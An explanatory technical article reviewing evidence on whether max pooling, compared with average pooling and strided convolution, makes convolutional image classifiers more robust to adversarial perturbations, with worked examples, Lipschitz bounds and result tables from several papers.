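# Does max pooling make image classifiers more or less robust to adversarial perturbations?

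## Max pooling, invariance and adversarial perturbations

Max pooling shrinks the intermediate results of a convolutional neural network, the dominant kind of image classifier from 2012 until the early 2020s. It divides a grid of numbers into small windows and keeps only the largest number in each. The smaller numbers can change without affecting the output, as long as none exceeds the largest. Researchers disagree about whether this protects classifiers against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image chosen to make a classifier err. The disagreement is partly about what max pooling computes and partly about how to measure robustness, so both need exact definitions.

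### Pooling on a 4×4 grid

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input. At each position the layer multiplies the numbers under a filter by the filter's learned weights and adds up the products. The grid of sums from one filter is a feature map, and a high value in it marks a place where the filter's pattern (an edge, say) occurs in the image. Most networks then set negative values to zero, a step called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. Suppose the result is this feature map:

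$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3&2&0\\4&2&1&5\\0&1&7&2\\2&6&3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The pooling window is the block of values that yields one output, and the stride is the number of positions the window moves between outputs. A 2×2 window with stride 2 divides the grid into four non-overlapping blocks. In the table, a slash separates the rows of the output.

| Operation | Rule | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | Largest value in each window | 4, 5 / 6, 7 |
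| Average pooling | Mean of each window | 2.5, 2 / 2.25, 3.25 |
| Subsampling | Every second value in each direction | 1, 2 / 0, 7 |
| Strided convolution | Weighted sum of each window, here with weights 1, −1 / 1, 0 | 2, 3 / 1, 8 |
| Global max pooling | Largest value in the whole map | 7 |
| Global average pooling | Mean of the whole map | 2.5 |

Unlike max pooling, average pooling and subsampling, a strided convolution has weights that the network learns. With a 2×2 window, weights of ¼ in every position would make it average pooling, and a weight of 1 in the top-left corner and 0 elsewhere would make it subsampling. No choice of weights would make it max pooling, because the maximum is not a weighted sum. In a real network, a strided convolution also sums over all the channels of the previous layer, whereas pooling treats each feature map separately.

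Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, put the pooling operations into one formula. For the values $x_i$ in a window, they take the $p$-norm

$$s=\Big(\sum_i |x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The top-left window holds 1, 3, 4 and 2. With $p=1$ the formula gives 10, which is four times the mean. With $p=2$ it gives about 5.48, and with $p=10$ about 4.02. As $p$ grows, the largest value dominates the sum and the result approaches 4, the maximum.

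### Small changes, small shifts and resolution

Max pooling has three effects that are easy to confuse. The first is that a value below the maximum can change without affecting the output, as long as it doesn't exceed the maximum. The top-right window holds 2, 0, 1 and 5. Raising the 2 to 4.9 leaves the output at 5, while raising the 5 by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. Average pooling has no such threshold, so changing any of the four values by 0.1 moves the mean by 0.025.

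Moving values within a window doesn't affect max pooling, but moving them across a window's border can change the output. If the 3 and the 4 in the top-left window trade places, max pooling gives the same output, as does average pooling, since neither depends on the order of values within a window. If the whole grid moves one column to the right and zeros fill the gap, the max-pooled output goes from 4, 5 / 6, 7 to 4, 3 / 2, 7, because the 5 has left the grid and the 6 has crossed into the window that holds the 7. Max pooling therefore falls well short of full shift invariance, which would require the output to stay the same when the whole image moves by some pixels.

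The loss of resolution comes from the stride and has nothing to do with the maximum. Slide the same 2×2 window with stride 1 and the output has nine values:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&3&5\\4&7&7\\6&7&7\end{pmatrix}$$

Keeping every second value in each direction leaves 4, 5 / 6, 7, which is the output at stride 2. Max pooling with stride 2 is therefore a dense maximum followed by subsampling, and a designer can use either step without the other. Strided convolution splits the same way. Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022) point out in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* that software often runs it as an ordinary convolution and then discards every second point.

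### Why networks adopted max pooling, and why later ones use less of it

Shift-tolerant networks predate max pooling. In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980) built a pattern recogniser based on a model of the visual cortex, with two alternating kinds of unit. An S-cell detects a feature at one position. A C-cell collects the outputs of neighbouring S-cells that detect the same feature and responds strongly whenever at least one of them does. When the pattern moves a little, a different S-cell responds and the C-cell stays active. Fukushima's equation for the C-cell takes a weighted sum, reduces it by an inhibitory term, and passes the result through a function of the form $x/(\alpha+x)$, which levels off for large inputs, rather than taking a literal maximum.

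The maximum operation itself also has a biological precedent. In *Benefits of Max Pooling in Neural Networks*, Matoba, Dimitriadis and Fleuret (2023) cite both Fukushima's work and Riesenhuber and Poggio's 1999 model of object recognition in the cortex as antecedents. Riesenhuber and Poggio compared a cell that sums its inputs with one that takes their maximum. The summing cell's response grows with the size of the object, and several weak matches can add up to the same response as one good match. The maximum depends only on the best match, so it changes less when the object grows or when other objects surround it.

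Max pooling became standard with the first deep networks to win image-recognition contests. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet challenge, used max pooling after some of its five convolutional layers (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reprinted 2017). The VGG networks shrank their feature maps only by max pooling (Simonyan and Zisserman, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, 2014). Their convolutions all had stride 1 and padding that preserved the resolution. Five max pooling layers, with 2×2 windows and stride 2, each halved the resolution, taking a 224×224 image down to 7×7.

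In the same year, Springenberg and colleagues asked whether pooling was necessary. They saw three ways it might help: by making the representation more invariant, by shrinking the feature maps so that later layers cover more of the image, or by keeping the channels separate, which could make training easier. They guessed that only the shrinking mattered, and tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. They took three base networks with max pooling, A, B and C, and trained three variants of each. The figures are classification error rates in per cent, without data augmentation.

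| Variant | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base network with max pooling | 12.47 | 10.20 | 9.74 |
| No max pooling, larger stride in the preceding convolution | 13.46 | 10.98 | 10.19 |
| Extra convolution before each max pooling layer | 10.21 | 9.33 | 9.31 |
| Strided convolution in place of max pooling | 10.30 | 9.10 | 9.08 |

The fair comparison is between the last two rows, because replacing a pooling layer with a convolution adds weights, and the extra-convolution variant has the same number of weights as the network without pooling. Their accuracy differs by at most a quarter of a percentage point. Springenberg and colleagues concluded that pooling can help to regularise a network but is not strictly necessary for high accuracy, at least on small images. They tested only unaltered images, so the experiment does not show how pooling affects robustness to attacks.

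Later designs also rely less on max pooling. Deep residual networks (ResNets) have connections that skip layers, which allows much greater depth. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes their layout as a 7×7 convolution with stride 2, one max pooling layer with a 3×3 window and stride 2, and then stages that shrink the maps by strided convolution. *No More Strided Convolutions or Pooling* (2022) counts four strided convolutions and one max pooling layer in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Together these shrink the maps 32-fold, as in VGG, but max pooling does only one of the five halvings. ResNets also use global average pooling before the final classifier (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). The Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and relates them through a mechanism called attention, has no max pooling layers. Some convolutional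 networks still in use have none either. *Evaluation of Convolutional Neural Network For Image Classification* (2026) describes one for farm and city images that shrinks its maps by strided convolution so that the network can learn how best to do so.

A learned replacement may match max pooling in accuracy and still compute something else. Two values have an exact formula in terms of ReLU,

$$\max(a,b)=\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)+a+b\big),$$

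and repeating it in pairs gives the maximum of $d$ values in $\lceil\log_2 d\rceil$ layers, so two layers for a 2×2 window. Matoba and colleagues studied what happens with less depth. They considered all weighted sums of maxima over smaller subsets of the window, and proved that for inputs between 0 and 1 even the best such sum is off by $1/2^d$ somewhere, or 1/16 for four values. The gap matters most where one value stands far above its neighbours. Since networks without max pooling do well, they infer that such inputs are uncommon in natural images. An attacker, however, is free to look for uncommon inputs.

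### Budgets, attacks and adversarial training

Let $x$ be an image with correct label $y$, and let $f(x)$ be the class that the network assigns to it. An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ for which $f(x+\delta)\neq y$, although $\delta$ is small enough to leave the right answer as it was. A budget $\varepsilon$ makes "small" precise. The two usual kinds are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}\le\varepsilon,$$

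where $i$ runs over every colour value of every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each colour value, while an ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. On CIFAR-10, a common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary image file. Each image has 3,072 colour values, and shifting all of them by eight steps gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. The common ℓ2 budget of 0.5 rules that out, but it allows an attacker to change one value by half the scale. A result under one budget is therefore weak evidence about the other.

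Clean accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. Robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the network's real robustness because a better attack may find perturbations that a weaker one missed, and much of the argument over max pooling is about this possibility.

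The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, is the simplest of the standard attacks. It needs the loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, the quantity that training pushes down, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. To a first approximation, a perturbation raises the loss by $\sum_i\delta_i g_i$, where $g=\nabla_xL$ is the gradient with respect to the image. Under an ℓ∞ budget this sum is largest when every $\delta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$. Hence one step:

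$$x'=x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The approximation can fail over a step that long. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many shorter steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x'_{n+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x'_n+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_xL(\theta,x'_n,y)\big)\big\}.$$

The clipping moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Attackers usually repeat the procedure from several random starting points within the budget and keep any perturbation that works. For an ℓ2 budget, they step along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shorten the total perturbation if it exceeds the budget.

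AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks that researchers use as a common benchmark. It includes a version of PGD that adapts its step size, and an attack that uses only the network's outputs on altered images, without gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if every attack fails on it.

Measured robustness can depend heavily on the choice of attack. Grabinski and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 variant on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and reached a clean accuracy of 95.08%. Its accuracy fell to 34.08% under FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and to 7.15% under PGD with a budget of only 1/255.

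Adversarial training is the main defence. It looks for weights that keep the loss low even under the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

In each training step, the trainer attacks the current network to obtain perturbed images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. Multi-step attacks such as PGD make this slow, and adversarial training methods typically take seven to fifteen times as long as ordinary training. FGSM is much faster but can fail badly. When Grabinski and colleagues trained the same type of network with FGSM at 8/255, it scored 90.37% against FGSM, 0.16% against PGD and zero against AutoAttack. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, where the network learns to withstand the attack used in training and almost nothing else.

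### The rival answers

Researchers disagree about whether max pooling makes image classifiers more or less robust to adversarial perturbations. Matoba and colleagues suggest it makes them more robust, because a pooled feature can change in only one direction, that of its largest input, whereas a random perturbation will generally alter the output of a convolution with ReLU. Those who favour average pooling answer that a mean dilutes a change to one value, while a maximum can pass it on at full size. Another objection is that max pooling maps clearly different inputs to the same output and so leaves blind spots. Some researchers suspect that shift invariance itself lowers robustness, rather than the choice of pooling operation. Others, including Grabinski and colleagues, blame subsampling, which causes aliasing, where fine detail turns into false coarse structure because too few values remain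 to represent it. Max pooling may also only appear to improve robustness through gradient masking, in which it misleads attacks that follow the gradient but doesn't remove the adversarial perturbations.

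## The case that max pooling makes networks more robust

The argument for max pooling is that few of its inputs affect its output. Matoba and colleagues compare it with the layer that usually replaces it, a strided convolution followed by ReLU. While one value in a window stays the largest, the maximum can change only if that value changes. In a convolution, the trained weights are almost never exactly zero, so changing any value changes the weighted sum. Even a perturbation only weakly aligned with the weights has some effect. Matoba and colleagues conclude that max pooling can be more robust than the strided convolution with ReLU.

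Matoba, Dimitriadis and Fleuret became more cautious about the robustness argument over time. In the first version of their paper, *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling* (2022), they put it in the main text and concluded that robustness may be a reason to keep max pooling. In the 2023 version, they moved it to an appendix, in a section they call "short and speculative".

The argument that a random perturbation will in general change the output of a convolution with ReLU is weaker than it sounds, because such a perturbation touches every value, including the largest, and so will in general change a maximum too. For small changes, the maximum of four values is a weighted sum with a weight of 1 on the largest value and 0 on the others. The perturbations that have no effect on a weighted sum of four values form a three-dimensional space, whichever values carry the weight. ReLU also has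 a flat region. If the weighted sum is −0.4, the output stays at zero until the sum has risen by more than 0.4. The difference is that max pooling gives zero weight to all but the largest value, and the weights stay the same until another value overtakes it.

### A window with one strong value

A 2×2 window that holds 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 has a maximum of 0.9 and a mean of 0.375. The three smaller values can change without affecting the maximum, as long as none rises above 0.9. A change to any one of them moves the mean by a quarter of that change.

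| Change to one value | Effect on the maximum | Effect on the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 rises to 0.5 | None | +0.1 |
| 0.9 rises to 1.3 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| 0.9 falls to 0 | −0.6 | −0.225 |
| 0.1 rises to 1.7 | +0.8 | +0.4 |

A large change to one value therefore moves the maximum more than the mean if it affects the largest value, or if it lifts a small value far above the rest. Raising the 0.1 moves the maximum more than the mean only if the increase is greater than about 1.07.

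Now suppose an attacker can change all four values at once, each by at most ε. This ε differs from the pixel budget because the layers before the pooling can enlarge or shrink a change to the image. The largest value can fall to 0.9 − ε while the second largest rises to 0.3 + ε, and they meet at ε = 0.3. In general, another value can become the largest only when the gap between the top two is below 2ε. The output doesn't jump when this happens, because the two values are equal at the switch, but it then depends on a different position in the feature map.

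In a flat window such as 0.90, 0.88, 0.87 and 0.85, an ε just above 0.01 is enough to change which value is largest. Raising any of the four values a little can raise the output, but lowering the output still requires lowering several values together. The protection is therefore substantial only where one value is well above its neighbours. Matoba and colleagues themselves infer that windows with such a gap are uncommon in natural images, and if they are right, the protection applies to few windows. However, they base this inference on the accuracy of networks without max pooling, not on measured gaps in the feature maps of trained networks.

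### Worst-case sensitivity

An attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random, so the more relevant quantity is the largest effect a change of a given size can have. An operation's gain, or Lipschitz constant, is the largest possible ratio of the size of the change in its output to the size of the change in its input.

Let $a$ be the original window of $k$ values and $b=a+n$ the perturbed one. Every $b_i$ is at most $\max_j a_j+\|n\|_\infty$, so the maximum can rise by at most $\|n\|_\infty$. The same reasoning with $a$ and $b$ exchanged limits the fall, which gives

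$$\Big|\max_i b_i-\max_i a_i\Big|\le\|n\|_\infty .$$

Raising only the largest value by ε reaches this limit, so the maximum has a gain of 1 under an ℓ∞ budget. The mean also has a gain of 1, because the budget allows all $k$ values to shift by ε in the same direction, which shifts the mean by ε. Averaging therefore has no advantage in the worst case, even though it dilutes a change to any single value.

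Under an ℓ2 budget the two come apart. An attacker can spend the whole length of the perturbation on the largest value, so the maximum still has a gain of 1. For the mean, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\Big|\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k n_i\Big|\le\frac{\sqrt k\,\|n\|_2}{k}=\frac{\|n\|_2}{\sqrt k}.$$

A perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.2 can raise the maximum of the example window by 0.2. It can raise the mean by at most 0.1, by adding 0.1 to each of the four values. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) derives the same ℓ2 bounds, though the paper is mostly about random noise.

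| Operation on a window of $k$ values | ℓ∞ gain | ℓ2 gain |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | $1/\sqrt k$ |
| Reading one fixed value (subsampling) | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted sum with weights $w_i$ | $\sum_i\lvert w_i\rvert$ | $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$ |

Subsampling has the same gains as max pooling because it passes on one value from each window without scaling it. Max pooling does the same as long as the same value remains the largest, but the image determines which value it passes on.

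For a strided convolution, the gain depends on the learned weights. Weights of 1, −1, 1 and 0 give an ℓ∞ gain of 3 and an ℓ2 gain of about 1.73. On the example window, the output is 0.9 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8, and an attacker with ε = 0.1 can raise it to 1.1. Weights of ¼ would give the lower gains of the mean. A real convolution also sums over many channels, which adds more terms. ReLU cannot raise these gains because it never moves two numbers further apart.

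These figures hold for a whole layer only if its windows don't overlap. If they overlap, one input value can be the largest in several windows, and changing it then changes several outputs. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) gives the general rule that if each value belongs to at most $m$ windows, the layer's gain under the ℓp norm is at most $m^{1/p}$. For square windows of side $k$ and stride $s$, *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) gives $m$ as $\lceil k/s\rceil^2$ and the ℓ2 gain as $\sqrt m$.

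ResNets use a 3×3 window with stride 2, so $m=4$ and the ℓ2 gain is 2. If the largest value in four such windows is at the corner they share, raising it by 0.1 raises four outputs by 0.1 each, a change of length 0.2. Under ℓ∞ the gain stays at 1, because no single output moves by more than 0.1. The literature sometimes overlooks the effect of overlap. *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (2020), for example, gives max pooling layers a gain of 1 without restricting the claim to separate windows, although it accounts for overlap in average pooling, where its bound for the 3×3 case is ⅔. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) accounts for overlap in max pooling by giving the max function a Lipschitz constant of 1 and separately counting how often windows reuse a value.

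In the worst case, then, max pooling is at least as sensitive as average pooling over the same windows. Its sensitivity has a fixed upper limit, while that of a strided convolution can be above or below that limit. Neither comparison is enough to tell which network is more robust, because later layers can amplify a small change, and averaging also shrinks the differences between images that the classifier needs.

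Suppose an attacker wants the example window of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to pool to the same value as a window of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Under max pooling, the attacker has to lower the 0.9 by 0.4. Under average pooling, lowering all four values by 0.1 is enough, because the means differ by only 0.1. That perturbation is a quarter as large in the ℓ∞ norm and half as large in the ℓ2 norm. If the target window is instead 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, both kinds of pooling require the same ℓ∞ perturbation, but average pooling requires twice the ℓ2 perturbation. Max pooling therefore better protects evidence concentrated in one strong value, while average pooling better protects spread-out evidence under ℓ2. Experiments are needed to determine which kind of evidence a trained network relies on.

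### The experiments of 2023

Matoba and colleagues tested their hypothesis by replacing networks' max pooling layers with convolutions and attacking both versions with FGSM. They trained each network with three random seeds. The smaller networks are versions of LeNet, an early design with a few convolutional layers. Their max pooling uses 3×3 windows with stride 2.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the LeNet with max pooling has 259,106 parameters, and the variant that replaces each pooling layer with an extra convolution has 305,282. On CIFAR-10, the counts are 232,162 and 253,890. A third version, which merges each convolution and the pooling layer after it into one strided convolution, also has 232,162 parameters. The accuracy figures are means, in per cent.

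| Data | ε | Max pooling | Extra convolution | Strided convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 99.2 | 98.5 | – |
| MNIST | 1 | 98.3 | 97.7 | – |
| MNIST | 2 | 84.9 | 71.1 | – |
| MNIST | 3 | 76.0 | 55.6 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 82.9 | 80.9 | 80.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 45.6 | 45.2 | 46.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 22.6 | 21.1 | 19.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 18.0 | 15.1 | 12.4 |

The MNIST result is the best evidence in the appendix. Max pooling leads by 14 points at ε = 2 and 20 points at ε = 3, even though clean accuracy is nearly equal and the convolutional version has more parameters. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of network shows almost no difference at ε = 0.1, with the strided version marginally ahead. Max pooling leads only at larger budgets, where all three versions are approaching the 10% accuracy of random guessing.

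The appendix describes the ε values as ℓ∞ limits, but they probably refer to another scale or another norm. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ limit of 1 would let an attacker turn any image into any other, yet the MNIST network still classifies 98.3% of the digits correctly at ε = 1. Networks can still be compared with each other at the same ε, but not with results for budgets such as 8/255.

For the third experiment, they used a small ResNet with four max pooling layers, three with 2×2 windows and one with a 4×4 window just before the classifier. Conv-Large replaces each pooling layer with a convolution of the same window size. Conv-Small uses 1×1 convolutions instead. The strided version merges the first three pooling layers into the convolutions before them and replaces the last with a 1×1 convolution.

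| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Max pooling | Conv-Large | Conv-Small | Strided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 4.67 | 10.24 | 5.27 | 4.93 |
| Clean accuracy | 94.5 | 93.4 | 87.5 | 89.2 |
| ε = 0.01 | 90.0 | 88.7 | 82.0 | 83.9 |
| ε = 0.1 | 62.0 | 62.7 | 49.6 | 54.9 |
| ε = 0.3 | 48.0 | 48.4 | 33.8 | 38.9 |
| ε = 0.5 | 38.0 | 37.0 | 26.1 | 29.5 |

The network with max pooling has higher robust accuracy than Conv-Small and the strided version at every budget in the table, but it also has higher clean accuracy. At ε = 0.1 it retains 66% of its clean accuracy, against 62% for the strided version and 57% for Conv-Small. Its lead over the strided version is about seven points in robust accuracy but only four in the share retained. Conv-Small's results also vary a lot between seeds, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

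The design of the networks without max pooling explains much of their disadvantage. A 1×1 convolution with stride 2 uses one position in four and discards the rest. In both networks, the layer before the classifier is a 1×1 convolution with stride 4 on a 4×4 feature map, so the classifier receives only one position out of sixteen. Max pooling there would take the maximum over all sixteen. These comparisons therefore mix the effect of taking the maximum with the effect of discarding information, and a designer avoiding max pooling would be unlikely to choose this replacement.

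Conv-Large uses every position and matches max pooling to within about a point, slightly ahead at ε = 0.1 and slightly behind at ε = 0.5. Matoba and colleagues consider its size a drawback because it needs more than twice as many parameters for the same robust accuracy. But judging by the parameter counts, about three quarters of the additional 5.6 million belong to the single 4×4 convolution that replaces the last pooling layer. Replacing only the first three pooling layers would add about 1.4 million. The appendix includes neither that variant nor one with average pooling, which would add no parameters.

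Max pooling beats a reasonable alternative by a large margin in only one of the three comparisons, and that one uses the easiest data. All three use single-step FGSM, so a stronger attack could change the order.

### Tests with other attacks and networks

Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) come closest to a replication with stronger attacks in *SuperDeepFool*. They trained a ResNet-18 and a MobileNet, a compact convolutional network, with and without pooling layers. Their main attack, also called SuperDeepFool, searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted class, with no fixed limit on its size. It builds on an older method, DeepFool, which treats the network as linear around the current image and steps to the nearest class boundary. SuperDeepFool repeats this step until the class changes, then turns the perturbation to meet the boundary at a right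 angle, as the shortest perturbation must.

They also tested L2 pooling, which takes the square root of the sum of squares in each window (the formula that Springenberg and colleagues used, with $p=2$). In the table, the DeepFool and SuperDeepFool rows give the median ℓ2 length of the perturbations, and the other rows give robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

| Network | Attack | No pooling | Max pooling | L2 pooling |
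|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | DeepFool | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-18 | SuperDeepFool | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 9.3% | 28.0% | 26.2% |
| ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 1.1% | 17.2% | 16.3% |
| MobileNet | DeepFool | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| MobileNet | SuperDeepFool | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| MobileNet | PGD | 16.8% | 31.4% | 28.7% |
| MobileNet | AutoAttack | 8.7% | 21.3% | 20.2% |

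Max pooling still helps against strong attacks, but much less than a weak attack suggests. Under AutoAttack, the ResNet-18 has 17.2% robust accuracy with max pooling and 1.1% without it. Measured with DeepFool, max pooling roughly doubles the perturbation an attacker needs, but with SuperDeepFool the increase is about 30% for the ResNet-18 and 15% for the MobileNet. At the usual budget of 8/255, robust accuracy is zero with or without pooling. For comparison, SuperDeepFool needs a perturbation with a median length of 0.65 to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR-10.

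Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried to explain the robustness by examining the shape of the function the network computes. The average gradient with respect to the image had a length of 4.75 with max pooling and 7.04 without it. Max pooling also lowered their measure of curvature, which captures how quickly the gradient changes relative to its size, from 22.8 to 14.9. A shorter gradient means a small step changes the output less, and lower curvature means this stays true over a longer distance. Adversarial training has a far stronger effect, cutting the gradient's length from 9.54 to less than 1 in their comparison of ordinary and adversarially trained models.

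The results for L2 pooling are a problem for Matoba and colleagues' explanation. Every non-zero value in a window affects its output, so it lacks the single direction of change that is supposed to make max pooling robust. Its worst-case gain under ℓ∞ is $\sqrt k$, or 2 for a window of four, twice that of max pooling. Yet under AutoAttack it comes within about a point of max pooling on both networks. The two kinds of pooling seem to share whatever helped these networks. The benefit may not come from pooling itself, because the comparison removes all pooling layers with no account of what shrinks the feature maps in their place, and it gives no clean accuracies.

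Two more recent papers compare max pooling directly with average pooling. In *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, Luu and Luu (2025) studied spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses. They trained ResNets of three depths on three datasets without any defence, then replaced max pooling with average pooling and trained again. Under seven steps of PGD at 8/255, average pooling lowered robust accuracy in all nine cases, by 2.7 to 8.6 points. The 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 fell from 34.3% to 25.7%. Clean accuracy rose in all nine cases, from 73.8% to 75.8% for that network. Under FGSM, the differences were mostly about a point, and average pooling was slightly more robust in two cases.

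Luu and Luu attribute this to sparse gradients. Max pooling passes the gradient back only to the largest value in each window and gives the others zero, whereas average pooling divides it among them all. Under an ℓ∞ budget, a small perturbation can raise the loss by at most ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so more zeros mean a smaller possible increase, other things being equal. But zeros can also keep an attack from finding perturbations that would still fool the network. Luu and Luu acknowledge that misleading gradients may have influenced their benchmark results, and they checked that the gradients had stable, non-zero lengths. This problem is a greater concern for spiking networks than for ordinary ones, because a spike has no useful derivative and the attack has to use a smooth substitute.

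In vision transformers, the evidence is mixed. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025) takes a pretrained transformer and varies only the last step, which combines the vectors for all image patches into one. It bounds how far the combined vector can move when the input changes. The bound for average pooling contains a factor of $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ patches, and the bound for max pooling contains a factor of $\sqrt{\min(n,d)}$, where $d$ is the length of each vector. With 100 patches and vectors longer than 100, these factors are 0.1 and 10. The figures below are the success rates of FGSM in per cent, so lower means more robust.

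| Data | ε | Average | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3/255 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 10.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 28.2 | 26.0 | 10.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3/255 | 32.4 | 31.8 | 20.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 41.4 | 38.1 | 20.7 |

Max pooling does better than average pooling in three of the four rows, even though its bound is a hundred times looser in the example above. The differences are small, between 0.6 and 3.4 points, and the results in the sum column are a reason to distrust them. The sum is the mean multiplied by the number of patches, so a linear classifier on top can compute the same function from either. Yet FGSM succeeds far less often against the sum, and raising the budget from 3/255 to 8/255 makes almost no difference. The most likely reason is that the larger numbers make the classifier's output so extreme that the gradient almost vanishes, which leaves FGSM without a usable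 direction.

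## The case that average pooling resists perturbations better

The case for average pooling starts with random noise. If each value in a window has an independent error, some errors are positive and others negative, so averaging cancels most of them. Max pooling passes on the full error of whichever value is largest after the errors are added. When several values are nearly equal, that is usually the one with the largest positive error. An attacker's changes are neither random nor independent, so the argument needs a further step before it applies to adversarial perturbations.

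### Random errors in one window

We can compare a flat window of four values, all 0.5, with the earlier example window of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 by adding the same errors to both: −0.06, +0.10, +0.03 and −0.09.

| Window | With noise | Error of the mean | Error of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.44, 0.60, 0.53, 0.41 | −0.005 | +0.10 |
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.84, 0.40, 0.23, 0.01 | −0.005 | −0.06 |

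The maximum includes the largest error in the flat window, while in the other window it is a single noisy value whose error could have been positive or negative.

Kim and colleagues prove the general version for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The mean of $k$ values has an expected error of zero and a mean squared error of $\sigma^2/k$. The maximum's expected error is never negative. When the largest value exceeds the others by many σ, the maximum's mean squared error approaches $\sigma^2$, the same as for reading a single value. When all the values are equal, the error grows with the window size. The table gives their calculated figures for that case, with σ = 1.

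| Values in the window | Mean: squared error | Maximum: average error | Maximum: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | +1.03 | 1.55 |
| 9 | 0.11 | +1.49 | 2.56 |
| 16 | 0.06 | +1.77 | 3.41 |
| 36 | 0.03 | +2.12 | 4.72 |

Most of the maximum's squared error comes from a steady upward offset. For four values, the offset accounts for 1.06 of the 1.55, leaving a variance of 0.49. For nine values, the variance is 0.36. The maximum of a flat window therefore varies less than a single noisy value, and its variance falls as the window grows. The offset can still do harm by reducing the contrast between windows, because noise raises the maximum of a flat window but barely changes it where one value is well above the rest.

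The error also has to be compared with the signal. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the network must distinguish the window 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 from 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1. The means differ by 0.1, which is twice their noise of 0.05, while the maxima differ by 0.4, about four times their noise. If all four values differed by 0.1 instead, the means would still differ by twice their noise, but the maxima would differ by only about as much as theirs. The trade-off between concentrated and spread-out evidence thus holds for random noise too. Averaging $k$ values raises the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $\sqrt k$ when every value carries the evidence, and lowers it by the same factor when only one does.

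### Gaussian noise in trained ResNets

Kim and colleagues also tested pooling methods in whole networks. They trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five sets of photographs, with five random seeds each, and changed only the single pooling layer near the input. The three versions used max pooling, average pooling, and plain subsampling, which takes the value at a fixed position in each window. They added Gaussian noise only at test time, with a standard deviation between 10% and 22% of the full brightness range. The figures are percentage accuracy on the noisy test images.

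| Data | Max pooling | One fixed value | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 41.8 | 42.3 | 49.3 |
| Objects (Caltech-101) | 57.2 | 56.7 | 60.8 |
| Aircraft | 27.3 | 24.7 | 43.1 |
| Birds | 26.1 | 25.6 | 26.8 |
| Cars | 42.2 | 46.9 | 51.2 |

Average pooling also beat max pooling on all five datasets in two other designs, ResNet-50-D and ResNet-101-D. Its lead across the fifteen comparisons ranges from 0.4 to 15.8 points. Better accuracy on clean images does not explain the lead. In the ten comparisons with those two designs, clean accuracy differs by at most 1.6 points, and it is higher with max pooling in seven of the ten.

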